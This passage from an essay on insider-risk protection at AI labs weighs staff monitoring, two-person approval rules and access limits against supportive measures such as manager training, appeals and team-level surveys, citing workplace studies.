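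His advice could also apply to monitoring staff, although that isn't its subject. If an AI can match an engineer's late-night download to a scheduled backup, it can close the alert before any colleague reads her messages. A spy might learn what kinds of activity the system ignores, so people would have to review a sample of the alerts it closed. Allowing an AI to suspend staff would be much harder to justify, because nearly everyone it suspended would be innocent.

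Given these numbers, investigators should also start by assuming that an alert has an ordinary explanation, and look for evidence of innocence as carefully as for evidence of guilt. In an experiment by the psychologist Philip Tetlock (1985), people who knew in advance that they would have to justify their judgements were less inclined to blame someone's behaviour on his character and ignore his circumstances. A lab might encourage the same care by telling its investigators at the start of each case that an independent person will question their reasoning.

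A lab can often deal with a suspicious transfer without judging the person who started it. It can pause the transfer until a second engineer approves it, which delays an innocent employee by a few minutes but means a thief would have to persuade a colleague.

### The case for stricter limits

The best argument for technical controls is that they can reduce how much a lab has to suspect its staff. Without them, an open lab's secrets are exposed even if everyone who works there is loyal. RAND points out that research insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's expertise. In a lab where almost anyone can search most of this material, an intruder needs only one employee's account. The researchers from Hacktron AI got into OpenAI's shared repository this way.

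A two-person rule makes a lab less dependent on any one person's loyalty. Suppose five of a lab's 5,000 staff would help steal the weights. If one of them asks to copy the weights and the lab picks a second person at random to approve the request, the chance of picking another of the five is four in 4,999, or less than one in 1,000. The real chance would be higher, because only a small group would be qualified to approve the request, and a busy approver might click "yes" without reading it. America's National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose controls the SL5 draft adapts, suggests rotating approvers to make collusion harder.

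Limits on access and outgoing data also benefit staff. A blackmailer has less reason to threaten an engineer who can't copy the weights alone, although the Northern Bank robbers got around a two-person rule by kidnapping two managers' families. If secrets leak and only 12 people had access, the lab can leave everyone else out of its investigation. A cap on outgoing data applies to everyone, including the chief executive, so it doesn't single anyone out as a suspect.

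Access limits give less protection to ideas that people remember, and access can become a sign of status. If a lab removes a researcher's access to the files of a project she helped to start, she may think the lab no longer trusts her, especially if a rival on her team still has access. Greenberg's study of pay cuts suggests that an honest explanation would lessen the hurt without removing it. A published rule about who needs access to what would also help, as would a quick way to get access back when a job changes.

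### Pairing controls with support

Advocates of positive deterrence recommend matching each control with a form of support that offsets its side effects.

One of these combinations is monitoring with more autonomy. A lab might log every access to its training code but let researchers choose their own hours, tools and experiments. Angela Martin and colleagues reported in 2016 that employees who feel empowered are less dissatisfied with monitoring, and Thiel and colleagues' finding about fair treatment is consistent with this. Neither study measured theft of secrets. Autonomy can also create risks if people get more freedom than they have the skill to use. For example, an excellent researcher who is free to set up her own server may leave it open to the internet.

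Another recommendation is to combine punishment with a confidential way to complain or appeal. Its supporters usually cite a 2007 article by Thomas Lawrence and Sandra Robinson, who argued that using power over staff frustrates them, and that frustrated staff misbehave. The article is theoretical, so it explains why an appeal might help without showing that it does. Even if the theory is wrong, an appeal gives a lab a chance to correct its mistakes. When OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, an independent reviewer could have examined the evidence from both sides. The result might have been the same, but their colleagues would have had more reason to accept it.

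The evidence for training supervisors is better. Greenberg (2006) studied 467 nurses at four hospitals, two of which had changed their pay policy in a way that reduced nurses' pay. Supervisors at one of those two hospitals, and at one of the other two, learned to treat staff with more respect and explain decisions properly. Nurses whose pay had fallen slept badly, but those with trained supervisors slept better than those without, and the difference was still there six months later. With only four hospitals, other differences between them could have contributed to this result. The study measured insomnia, which is relevant to careless mistakes but of little use for judging the risk of espionage.

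AI labs may need this training more than most employers. Benson and colleagues (2019) found that companies tended to promote their best salespeople, who often made worse managers than less successful colleagues would have. A lab that has grown fivefold in two years has probably promoted many excellent researchers who had never managed anyone. They need to practise difficult conversations, such as telling an engineer that he is losing access to a project, with someone who can give them feedback.

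Some advocates also want companies to judge managers partly by how engaged their staff are. This would give managers a reason to use the training, but it could tempt them to press their teams for good scores, just as bonuses encouraged cheating in the mock attacks at Y-12.

Labs also need to measure support team by team, because an average can hide a bad manager. Suppose a lab with 1,000 staff asks how well supported they feel on a scale of one to five. If one team of eight scores 1.5 and everyone else scores 4.2, the average is 4.18. Nobody would spot a problem from that figure, but those eight people might include the lab's only experts on a secret training method.

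Survey results for small teams can reveal who said what. If three people in a team of eight complain about their manager, he may guess who they are. An outside firm could collect the answers, combine the results from the smallest teams and pass on only the general findings. Advocates of positive deterrence want insider risk programmes to help HR with these surveys, but staff will be less honest if they think the security team can read their answers. A lab could let the programme see only which departments need attention. Nobody seems to have tested whether team-by-team surveys reduce insider incidents.

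A lab that is about to restrict access anyway could test some of these combinations at little extra cost. It could introduce the same limits everywhere, but have trained managers in a randomly chosen half of its teams explain the reasons, ask which limits get in the way and offer a quick appeal. The other teams would get the usual memo. The lab could then compare how often people in each group bypassed the limits, how long they waited for access they needed, and how many resigned over the next year. Bypassing is common enough for a single lab to measure. However, teams talk to each other, and those that got only the memo might resent it.
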